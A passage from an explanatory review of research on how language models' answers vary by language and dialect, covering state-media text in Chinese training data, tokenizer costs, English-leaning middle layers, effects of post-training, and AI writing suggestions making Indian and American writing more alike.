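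To compare the effects of language and developer, Lim and Röttger measured how far apart the distributions of stances were, on a scale where 0 means identical. The average gap was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese developers, a statistically significant but small difference. Language mattered more for most China issues, such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, while the developer mattered more for most American issues, such as US influence in Latin America. A related study described in PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* also found that both the developer's region and the prompt's language affected a model's ideological leaning.

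### State media in the training text

Chinese-language text may be more favorable to China's government because its writers favor the government, or because the government controls what people can publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated the second explanation in six linked studies, published in Nature as *State media control influences large language models*.

The researchers started with two collections of articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected: 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's thought. They then looked for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents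 that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of them.

Companies don't publish the training data of commercial chatbots, so the team looked for traces of it. They gave models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. The models completed these phrases at least as often as common phrases from the Chinese web.

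To test cause and effect, the team gave an open model, Llama 2 13B, extra training on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects and dates, or ordinary web text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model called China an autocratic country, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it called China a democracy.

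All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so some of the change comes from Chinese text in general. The scripted news changed the answers most, which is good evidence that state control has an additional effect. However, the training was unusual because Llama 2 had previously been trained on little Chinese text and then received these articles in one concentrated batch, while a commercial model's training data scatters them among other text.

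The team then asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages. Nine research assistants compared the answers in pairs, translated into a single language, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time, so a generally more positive tone in Chinese can't explain this result. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o's answers and 88.2% for Claude Opus's, both higher than for the smaller models from the same companies. Real questions from users about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party gave similar results.

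The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of a language. The less free a country's press, the more favorable a model's answers about its government became when the question was in the local language instead of English. In the countries with the freest press, the language made little difference, or answers in the local language were slightly less favorable. These audits used models from 2024 or earlier, but Waight and colleagues have since repeated three of the six studies with current models, and the main results held.

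A correlation across countries could have other explanations. Critics of a government may publish in English or from exile, and some populations may think well of their leaders. Waight and colleagues accept that no single study is decisive and base their argument on how the six studies fit together. The Chinese evidence is much stronger because they could trace the same text from the scripts to the training data.

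English answers don't necessarily follow a Western government's line in the same way. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which leading chatbots were far more likely to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones. Training data drawn from a free press would include plenty of criticism of presidents and prime ministers.

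### More languages, and questions closer to home

China is an extreme case, and tests with more languages give less consistent results. Amayuelas and colleagues had 11 models each write ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones, on each of 14 topics and in each of 16 languages. For every combination of model, topic and language, they trained a program to distinguish the model's arguments for the position from those against it. The program then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two sides. The researchers call the average of these placements the neutral point.

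Language explained about 7% of the total variation in the neutral point, more than the choice of model did but far less than the exact wording of the prompt. Of the total variation, 88% arose among the ten neutral passages within each combination, mostly because their prompts were worded differently. The other 12% was systematic, and language accounted for 62% of that systematic part and the choice of model for 12% of it.

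Hardly any of the effect came from a language shifting answers in the same direction across topics. Arabic or Thai might move a model one way on gender and the other way on immigration. The models largely shared these patterns, with an average correlation of 0.61 between one model and the mean of the other ten. Amayuelas and colleagues found that the patterns matched neither countries' cultural values nor a grouping of the world into civilisations better than chance. This counts against the idea that writing in a language will bring out its speakers' culture.

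Two aspects of the method could distort these results. First, all the models received the same translated phrases, so an odd translation would shift their scores together and look like a shared effect of language. Second, the neutral point depends on how strongly the model argues in each language. If a model argues more mildly against a policy in Thai than in English, its neutral Thai passages will score differently even if their content is the same.

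Switzerland allows a neater test, because it puts the same national votes to people who speak German, French, Italian and Romansh. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight models how they would vote. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral. Mistral answered yes to 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh, but the Romansh figure excludes the 42% of questions it refused. Counting those refusals as no would lower the figure to about 48%. Mistral's change in Romansh looks more like trouble with a small language than a Romansh point of view. That can't explain Llama's results, because its significant differences all involved Italian, a much larger language. Llama answered yes to 94% of the questions in Italian and 54% to 65% in the other three languages.

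Models' answers differ more between languages when the question is about a dispute between countries. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on seven issues where the two sides speak different languages, such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In 36.7% of cases, a model reversed its position when the language changed. By contrast, *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested models in 14 languages on a political compass and found shifts of about 0.5 to 0.8 points. A model told to answer as a left-wing libertarian still scored closer to that corner of the compass than to the opposite one in every language. The paper treats language as a source of measurement error and doesn't take the shifts as proof that a model reasons like someone from a different culture.

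### Claude's manner in 20 languages

Experiments with fixed questions can miss differences in tone, which people may notice more than a political lean. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* examined 309,815 real conversations in which users asked for something subjective. The sample covered three Claude models and 20 languages equally. A Claude-based tool marked which of 339 values each reply expressed, and a statistical method condensed these into four scales, including warmth versus rigour.

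Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it joked more and praised users' ideas and work. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was most deferential in Arabic, most cautious in English, and most candid in Dutch, for example about its own errors. Anthropic suggests that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, might get different impressions of how good it is.

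Users in this study wrote what they liked, whereas the other studies held the question fixed. Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, but this can't remove every difference between a Hindi and a Russian conversation. The four scales also capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. A Claude model did the labelling, so any tendency to label Arabic politeness as warmth would affect the result.

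The pairing of English with Russian doesn't fit a simple divide between the West and everyone else. Some results resemble stereotypes of speakers, such as the blunt Dutch and the courteous Arabs. Claude may be following real conversational norms or a simplified version of them. Anthropic doesn't know the cause and says it is unsure how much of the variation is desirable.

### Whose views another language brings in

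These findings rule out the strong claim that chatbots give everyone the same Anglo-American answer, but they are weaker evidence that the answers in other languages represent the people who speak them. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared one model's civic and moral judgements in several languages with the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. The model's answers varied with the language, but this variation didn't preserve the moral differences between countries.

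How much the language matters seems to depend on the subject. In tests by Haslett and colleagues, asking in Chinese made little difference on questions such as divorce and casual sex, and Chinese models still answered more like Americans. It made a large difference on questions about Xi Jinping's government. One explanation is that the Chinese state publishes huge amounts of uniform text about its leaders and much less about casual sex. If so, a Chinese speaker may get the government's view on politics and a Western-looking view on private life, and may not hold either view.

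In *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had four models complete five stories about invented societies, each in 92 languages. On average, the stories did not lean towards English either, nor towards Chinese or Spanish. In three of the models, though, the stories in southern African languages clustered together near the English ones. The team machine-translated every story back into English before comparing them, which could have reduced the differences, especially for languages that the translation program handles badly.

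Many people also speak English outside the countries that produce most English text. In MIT Sloan's *Generative AI’s hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), Zhang, one of the researchers behind the Chinese and English tests, warns that people in Singapore and Malaysia who use chatbots in English may absorb individualist values from American training data. None of the experiments above measured whether users' values change in this way.

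### Prejudice against dialects of English

Comparing dialects allows a tighter test, because two sentences can have the same meaning and nearly the same words. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, Nature, 2024) applies this test to African American English, which has its own grammar. For example, "he be working" means that he works habitually.

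Their method comes from linguistics, where listeners rate recordings without knowing that the same person is speaking in two dialects. The team gave models a sentence in African American English or its equivalent in standard American English and asked what the speaker was like, without mentioning race. They then compared how likely the models were, for each dialect, to choose each adjective on a list that psychologists have used since the 1930s to record Americans' racial stereotypes.

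They tested five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives the models linked with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that those human studies had recorded. When the team mentioned Black people explicitly, the models' associations were much more positive. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of African American English speakers and 62.1% of standard English speakers. In a similar test of sentencing for murder, they sentenced 27.7% and 22.8% to death, respectively.

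Training with human feedback had made the models more polite about Black people without removing their hidden prejudice against the dialect, which companies would miss if they used only tests that mention groups by name. The trials are artificial, since no court decides guilt from one sentence, and the models dated from 2023 or earlier. The results show the direction of the bias better than its likely effect in practice.

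Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, studied ordinary replies by sending GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English: standard American and British, and African American, Indian, Irish, Jamaican, Kenyan, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean. The models' replies kept features of standard American English far more often than those of the other dialects, and the models often replied to messages in British spelling with American spelling. This is one of the few findings that point to a specifically American bias.

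Native speakers of each variety then rated the replies. GPT-3.5's replies to the eight less favoured varieties were rated 19% worse for stereotyping and 25% worse for demeaning content than its replies to the two standard ones. Telling the model to imitate the user's dialect did not solve the problem. When GPT-4 imitated the dialect, it seemed warmer and understood the messages better, but its replies were more stereotyped than GPT-3.5's.

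A later study suggests that this kind of prejudice persists in newer models and extends beyond English. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) compared sentences in seven regional dialects, including Bavarian, with standard German. Every model they tested linked the dialects with negative traits and showed the same prejudice when making decisions about people. Telling the models that someone spoke a dialect produced more bias than giving them text in the dialect, the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues found for race. Developers have trained models to be careful about race but may have paid much less attention to speakers of German dialects.

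## Where the skew enters during training

A model's bias against Bavarian speakers could come from its pretraining text or from later tuning, and the same uncertainty applies to most of the biases described so far. Companies publish little about either stage, so researchers rely on the few figures that developers have disclosed and on open models whose data, internal states and intermediate versions they can examine.

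### How much of the text is English

Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, sampled 100,000 of its longer documents and found that 43.0% were in English, 9.8% in Russian and 4.1% in Chinese. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) gives a similar figure for English, 42.1% of pages. English speakers make up only 18.5% of the world's population. Arabic speakers make up 4.1%, but only 0.7% of the pages are in Arabic.

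Estimates of English's share of the whole web differ. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism* puts it at about 20% of web pages, just ahead of Chinese at 19%. The first counts sites and the second counts pages, which matters because a multilingual site has pages in several languages. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented in its archive, and in 2024 it began inviting speakers of other languages to help correct this.

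The text that developers actually train on is much more English than the archive.

| Text | English | Chinese | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 43.0% | 4.1% | Sample |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 92.65% | not given | Disclosed |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 89.7% | 0.1% | Disclosed |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3% | 2.6% | Estimate |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7% | 16.2% | Estimate |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4% | 22.8% | Estimate |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9% | 3.1% | Estimate |

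The GPT-3 figure comes from *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026), which also reports that Claude 2's training text was nearly 90% English. Takase and Honda estimated the figures for newer models by having each one write 100,000 passages without a prompt, then counting the languages. For Llama 2, this method ranked the languages in roughly the order its developer had disclosed (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80). That check supports the order more than the exact percentages, so the difference between Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 means little. The difference between any of these models and Common Crawl is far too large to be explained by errors in the method.

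About 43% of Common Crawl's documents are in English, compared with about 90% of Llama 2's training text. The choices of Llama 2's developers therefore raised the ratio of English to everything else more than elevenfold.

### What the filters throw away

Some of the skew comes from a simple language filter. In *about language distribution*, a Hugging Face discussion opened by Leon-Leee, one open dataset's developers explain that they kept a web page only if a detector labelled it English with a score of at least 0.65, and discarded the rest unprocessed. Such a rule probably also loses pages that mix English with another language, as many Indian pages do.

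Quality filters come next. Google's C4, an early filtered version of Common Crawl, relied on lists of banned websites and toxic words, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Its multilingual version covers 101 languages, but many of them have little text, and the text in the smaller ones is much noisier. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers kept the best-scoring 10% or 33% of documents in 20 well-documented languages, including Russian, Arabic and Vietnamese, and picked documents at random in all others. Small languages therefore have less training text, and that text is less carefully chosen.

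These accounts describe what filters do, but they don't measure how filtering changes the mix of cultures in the data. Measuring that would require comparing the same set of pages before and after filtering, for example to see whether pages from Nigerian newspapers are kept as often as those from American ones.

### American English and everyone else's

English pages come from India, Nigeria and Australia as well as the United States, so a high share of English doesn't by itself make a model American. Nayeem and Rafiei estimated how much of the English in six open collections of training text was American, using 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as spellings in -ize and -ise. American spellings made up 73% to 87% on average, and American words 61% to 75%.

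Nayeem and Rafiei compare these shares with an even split, which is an unrealistic baseline because the United States has about five times Britain's population. American spelling also doesn't identify an American writer, since many people learn American English abroad and some British publishers prefer -ize. Above all, the count measures only wording, so a Kenyan editorial with American spelling adds to the American share.

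To see whether the preference carries over into answers, the pair wrote a program that looks up short phrases in large collections of American and British books. For each phrase it calculates:

score = log₂(frequency in American books / frequency in British books)

The program gives a phrase +2 if it is four times as common in American books as in British ones, and −2 if the reverse is true. It weights these scores, adds up each side and labels the text American or British, depending on which total is larger. It classed 69% to 79% of ten models' answers to encyclopaedic questions as American. When the prompt asked for British English, GPT-4o's share fell from 79% to 45%, but the share for StableLM 2, a model built in Britain, fell only from 74% to 70%. The three models that changed least were also the three smallest, so they may simply be bad at following the instruction. Some of the remaining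 "American" labels are also the program's errors, since it mislabels about one in ten British news passages as American in its own tests.

### Paying more for the same sentence

Before a model can learn from text or answer a prompt, its tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Developers usually build the list of tokens from a sample of text. They start with single bytes, the units computers use to store letters, and repeatedly merge the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token until the list reaches a set size. Common English words soon become single tokens, while words in languages that are rare in the sample may stay split into several.

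A typical tokenizer turns "I drink water" into three tokens. In Amharic the sentence is ውሃ እጠጣለሁ, which has seven letters and a space. Computers store each Amharic letter as three bytes, so a tokenizer with no Amharic byte combinations in its vocabulary would need 22 tokens, 21 for the letters and one for the space. Real tokenizers usually have some, so this is the worst case.

Companies generally charge developers by the token, and every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. If a text needs r times as many tokens as its English translation:

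cost = r × cost in English

usable context = context window / r

In the Amharic example, r is 22/3, or about 7.3. According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the number of tokens for the same content differed between languages by a factor of 2 to 15. At those ratios, a document that costs $1 to process in English would cost $2 to $15 in another language, and a window of 128,000 tokens would hold only as much content as 8,500 to 64,000 tokens of English. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) extended an earlier comparison of English and Japanese prices to 21 more languages and found the problem widespread. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) notes that waiting times also grow, because a model writes one token at a time.

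Newer tokenizers have larger vocabularies, so they encode all text in fewer tokens, but that doesn't necessarily close a gap in token counts. Nayeem and Rafiei measured this gap within English, on pairs where British and American English use different words.

| Tokenizer | Size of list | Tokens per American form | Tokens per British form | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100,000 | 2.27 | 2.64 | 1.16 |
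| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.21 | 2.57 | 1.16 |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.02 | 2.35 | 1.16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,000 | 2.37 | 2.67 | 1.13 |

Some of this gap may only reflect longer British words. The gap between languages could also have changed differently from the gap within English, though *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) still finds extra tokens for French and regional languages in this year's tokenizers. Developers also copy one another's tokenizers. StableLM 2, made by a British company, splits every word on Nayeem and Rafiei's list exactly as the tokenizer for GPT-4, made by an American company, does.

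Some models read raw bytes to avoid the problem. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* describes this as eliminating the disparity, though it makes sequences longer. In the Amharic example, reading raw bytes would only reduce the disparity, because the sentence takes 22 bytes and its English translation takes 13.

A tokenizer can influence what a model writes. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that models give a string a lower probability when it is split into many tokens than when it is a single token, which may make them less likely to produce text in languages with little training data. *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) cites research that attributes part of models' preference for Western items in Arabic to tokenization. The gap between Arab and Western items was smaller when the researchers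 tested the models in English.

### English words in the middle layers

A model processes a prompt in dozens of steps called layers, each of which adjusts a long list of numbers. After the last layer, a final operation turns the numbers into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can also apply this operation to the numbers in a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens, to get a rough idea of which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

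Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on Llama 2. Only 0.13% of its training text was Chinese, although that still came to 2.6 billion tokens. In one task, the model saw four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* (flower), and had to supply 花. The team chose words that were a single token in both Chinese and English so that they could read the two probabilities directly.

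In the largest version, which has 80 layers, neither language stood out in the first 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the most likely word was the English "flower", though neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers.

Wendler and colleagues believe the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, rather than translating the input into English, processing it, and translating the result back. They believe this because much of the information in the middle layers had no direct bearing on the next word. The shift toward English was also weaker when the task was only to repeat a Chinese word. They suspect that tokenization plays a part, since all the Chinese words in the test were single tokens but only 13% of the Russian ones were.

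Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, moved from single words to whole sentences. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but small grammatical words such as *le* and *du* did not. For sentences in Mandarin, the share of words that passed through English was 71% in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. Aya's developers had trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four, which suggests that with more varied training text, fewer words pass through English, though Schut and colleagues note that model size may matter too.

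The logit lens only shows a model's internal states, so the researchers also changed those states. They calculated how the model's internal numbers differed between sentences about a topic, such as animals, and other sentences. Adding that difference to the internal numbers while the model was writing steered it towards the topic. Differences calculated from English sentences worked better than those calculated from sentences in the output language, even when the model was writing in French or Mandarin. This is stronger evidence that the English-like states affect the output, though it could also mean that models represent topics more sharply in their strongest language.

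More recent work complicates the picture without overturning it:

- In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a model went from English into Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards. The probability of English grammatical words rose from 0.012 in layer 16 to 0.47 in layer 22 and was back to 0.03 by layer 33. A second method, which transplants internal states between runs, agreed that the middle layers first set a default of English and other common languages in the Latin alphabet.
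- *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) found that Qwen3 turned to English in earlier layers than two models adapted to Japanese, and warns that the logit lens is suggestive rather than causal evidence.
- *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) reports that the path through the layers differs substantially between models, while the subject of the text makes less difference.

The pull may be towards whichever languages dominate the training text, rather than English as such. *I play of the cello* (2026) cites research in which internal states leaned towards other dominant languages. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that a model's states in widely used languages resembled its states in English, and took this as a sign of an English-centred pathway. But similarity is symmetric, so the comparison can't show which language is the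 centre.

None of these experiments shows that a model reflects the values of English-speaking people, since a word like "flower" is no more tied to those values than *fleur* is. Wendler and colleagues raise the possibility that an English-leaning concept brings English associations with it, but leave its effects on behaviour to future work. Any such effect seems to have limits. Models give quite different answers about China's government in Chinese and in English, so an English-like middle stage evidently doesn't produce the same opinion in every language.

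### What tuning changed

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared nine models from before, during and after post-training. All are based on two small base models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Post-training started with supervised fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference tuning, in which people or another model compare answers and training rewards the kind they prefer.

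One study tested English dialects with transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints and the other guesses a secret word. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian, and the model had to guess the word from the conversation. The two base models guessed only about 5% and 8% of the words correctly, whatever the dialect. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on all three dialects, but unequally. For one version of Mistral, accuracy rose by 36.3 percentage points on American conversations, 27.9 on Nigerian ones and 20.3 on Indian ones. Across the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1% to as much as 17.1%.

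The gap looks small at the start partly because models that fail at nearly everything have little room to differ. Training on example answers then widened it, and preference tuning changed it much less.

In other languages, post-training mostly helped. Reading comprehension improved in most of the nine languages tested and never got significantly worse. Results were mixed on a second test, which required finding the answer in a passage, and they varied with the languages in the post-training examples. Two of the four chat models improved in most languages. One of them, Tülu, was trained on examples that were 13.1% non-English, apparently by accident. Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got significantly worse in six of the nine languages. All four models got worse in Bengali, and Tülu's training data included only 71 Bengali examples.

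To compare models with national opinion, Ryan and colleagues used 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with answers from the same seven countries. They measured how much closer a model's answers were to American opinion than to opinion in each of the other countries. This table gives the results for Llama 2.

| Compared with | American lead before post-training | American lead after |
|---|---|---|
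| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The figures are in percentage points. The other models moved similarly. The American lead over Germany and Australia did not change significantly. Post-training therefore moved the models away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinion, but no closer to Americans than to other Westerners.

### Who rated the answers

GPT-4 rated the answers for three of the four chat models in this study, which complicates the popular explanation that American raters teach models American tastes. People rated answers for the fourth, Llama 2 Chat, but that data is proprietary. Ryan and colleagues found better information on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, whose raters were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most human preference datasets since then lack these details. Chiu and colleagues, in their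 knowledge test, suspected a large contribution from Indian workers, but there is too little public information to tell whether they are right.

A reward model, which scores answers during preference tuning, can also have a bias that the language model trained with it doesn't pick up. Ryan and colleagues had the reward model behind Starling score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. It ranked only Morocco above the United States. For countries that Gallup had asked Americans about in 2017, its ranking was close to theirs (a rank correlation of 0.926). Yet Starling, after training with this reward model, ranked countries much as other models built from the same base model did. Preference tuning probably included no questions of this kind, so the scores couldn't change Starling's answers to them.

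American wording becomes more prominent during post-training. Nayeem and Rafiei checked 21 public post-training datasets and found that American forms were in the majority in every one. They made up 76% overall and 87% in the data on safety preferences. In all five model families they tested, the tuned version favoured American forms more strongly than the base version.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues found in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* that a model's internal answer probabilities can match human surveys better than its written answers do. Written answers therefore don't reveal everything a model has learned about a population.

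### Text, tuning or the test

The evidence that training data causes the skew is strongest for knowledge. Takase and Honda compared models on Japanese culture and found that scores rose with the amount of Japanese training, regardless of the total amount of training. On one quiz, Sarashina 2.2, a Japanese model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), scored 68.2, while the base version of Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion scored 48.4. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 27.5 to 65.5 after another developer trained it further on Japanese text. The trend is loose, since the models came from different developers with different methods, but a model is unlikely to outscore one about ten times its size by chance.

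The evidence that pretraining introduces the skew is weaker for values. The experiment with scripted Chinese news showed that extra text can change a model's opinions, so training mostly on English text could do so too. But before post-training, all of Ryan and colleagues' models agreed slightly more with Nigerians than with Americans, although English dominated their training text. This may be an artefact, because a base model that spreads its probability fairly evenly over the answer options will look most like whichever country is most divided. Either way, post-training reversed the order. Llama 2 already agreed slightly more with Americans than with Jordanians or Chinese people, and post-training widened those gaps.

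*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* attributes the skew more to the questionnaire than to the data, partly because models aimed at Chinese and Arabic speakers didn't move towards those cultures. Takase and Honda's estimates weaken that argument for the Chinese models. If more than three quarters of Qwen 2.5's training text was English, the data explanation predicts that its answers will lean Western. The questionnaire can explain why a model's nearest country changes from study to study, but not American spelling or an American emergency number in an answer to a French question, because these appear without a questionnaire.

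The evidence on defaults is clearest for tuning, because researchers can compare versions of the same model. The dialect gap and the OLMo models' preference for Japan or the United States both rose most sharply when the models were tuned on example answers. In open models, much of the example text came from earlier chatbots, so a bias in one company's model can pass into another's. This may partly explain why models from different countries resemble each other. Ryan and colleagues studied finished models, so they couldn't change one part of the training at a time. A cleaner test would be to tune the same base model on answers by writers from different countries and then compare the defaults.

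## Whether AI makes people's writing more alike

A model's defaults can pass into the emails, essays and stories that people write with its help. If millions of people accept suggestions from a few similar models, their writing may lose variety. It may also become more American if those models favour American habits. These are separate effects, and most experiments have measured only the loss of variety.

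### How researchers measure sameness

A program called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers then compare two vectors, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Two identical texts score 1. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, instead of the two in this example.

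The score for a group of texts is the average over all its pairs. Suppose that two Americans, A and B, write about pizza, and two Indians, C and D, write about biryani. Four texts make six pairs. With invented similarities of 0.8 for A–B and C–D, 0.4 for A–C and B–D, and 0.3 for A–D and B–C, the average is:

(0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 6 = 0.5

If an AI tool leads both Indians to write about pizza, all six pairs of texts might score 0.8 for similarity, raising the average to 0.8. But it would rise just as much if the tool led both Americans to write about biryani. The average shows that the texts have become more alike, but not whose style they have moved towards. To find that out, researchers have to compare the AI-assisted writing of one group with the unaided writing of the other.

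The scores also depend on the encoder and the length of the text. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that random pairs of Reddit comments had an average similarity of 0.92 with one encoder, 0.52 with another and 0.11 with a third. With the first encoder, the average was 0.904 when they cut 20,000 comments to their first 10 words, and 0.968 when they kept 150 words of the same comments. A study can therefore report that writing has become more alike just because people have started to write longer texts.

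### The same metaphor from different models

AI models can only make people's writing more alike if different models give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do, using 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots, such as "Write a metaphor about time" or a request for a motto for a social media page about success. Each of 25 models answered every request 50 times, at settings that allow plenty of randomness.

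A single model usually gave similar answers when it received the same request 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among those answers was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Different models also gave similar answers, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with the words "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models gave an identical motto, but both were versions of Qwen, so this is weaker evidence that models from different companies give similar answers.

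Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and a format, and often a length. They therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61.2% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models' answers are therefore more alike than the request alone explains, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

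The critique also corrects the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors about time as falling into two groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 of the original answers, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned anything to do with weaving. This is evidence against the two-group description, as they argue, but it also makes the answers about time look more uniform. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

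The problem persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on those 12 subjects, and the average similarity between metaphors from the same model was 0.805.

Neither team compared the models with people, who might also choose a river. The metaphor goes back at least to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts online, but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Without that comparison, the results show that models repeat themselves and each other, but not that they are less varied than the people who use them. The results also provide little evidence about an Anglo-American bias, because all the requests were in English and the river metaphor is not distinctively American.

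### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half (36 Indians and 29 Americans) saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept with the tab key.

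The suggestions saved both groups time. Indians took an average of 180 seconds per text with AI and 278 without it, or 35% less time. Americans took 161 seconds with AI and 232 without it, or 30% less. The difference between the two reductions was not statistically significant.

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because they gained more from each suggestion. This conclusion rests on a doubtful measure, which divides a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. Someone who writes 0.5 words per second scores 0.25 after accepting two suggestions but 0.1 after accepting five, even if the extra three did not slow them down. Indians accepted more suggestions, which lowers their scores. Better evidence that the suggestions suited Indians less well is that they changed or deleted accepted suggestions in a slightly larger share of their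 texts (63.5% compared with 59.4%).

The average similarity between an Indian's text and an American's text on the same subject rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. The table shows this and the other comparisons, with each rise divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Texts compared | Who used AI | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Indians with Indians | Everyone | 0.26 |
| Americans with Americans | Everyone | 0.33 |
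| Indians with Americans | Everyone | 0.44 |
| Indians with Americans | Only the Indians | 0.22 |
| Indians with Americans | Only the Americans | 0.12 |

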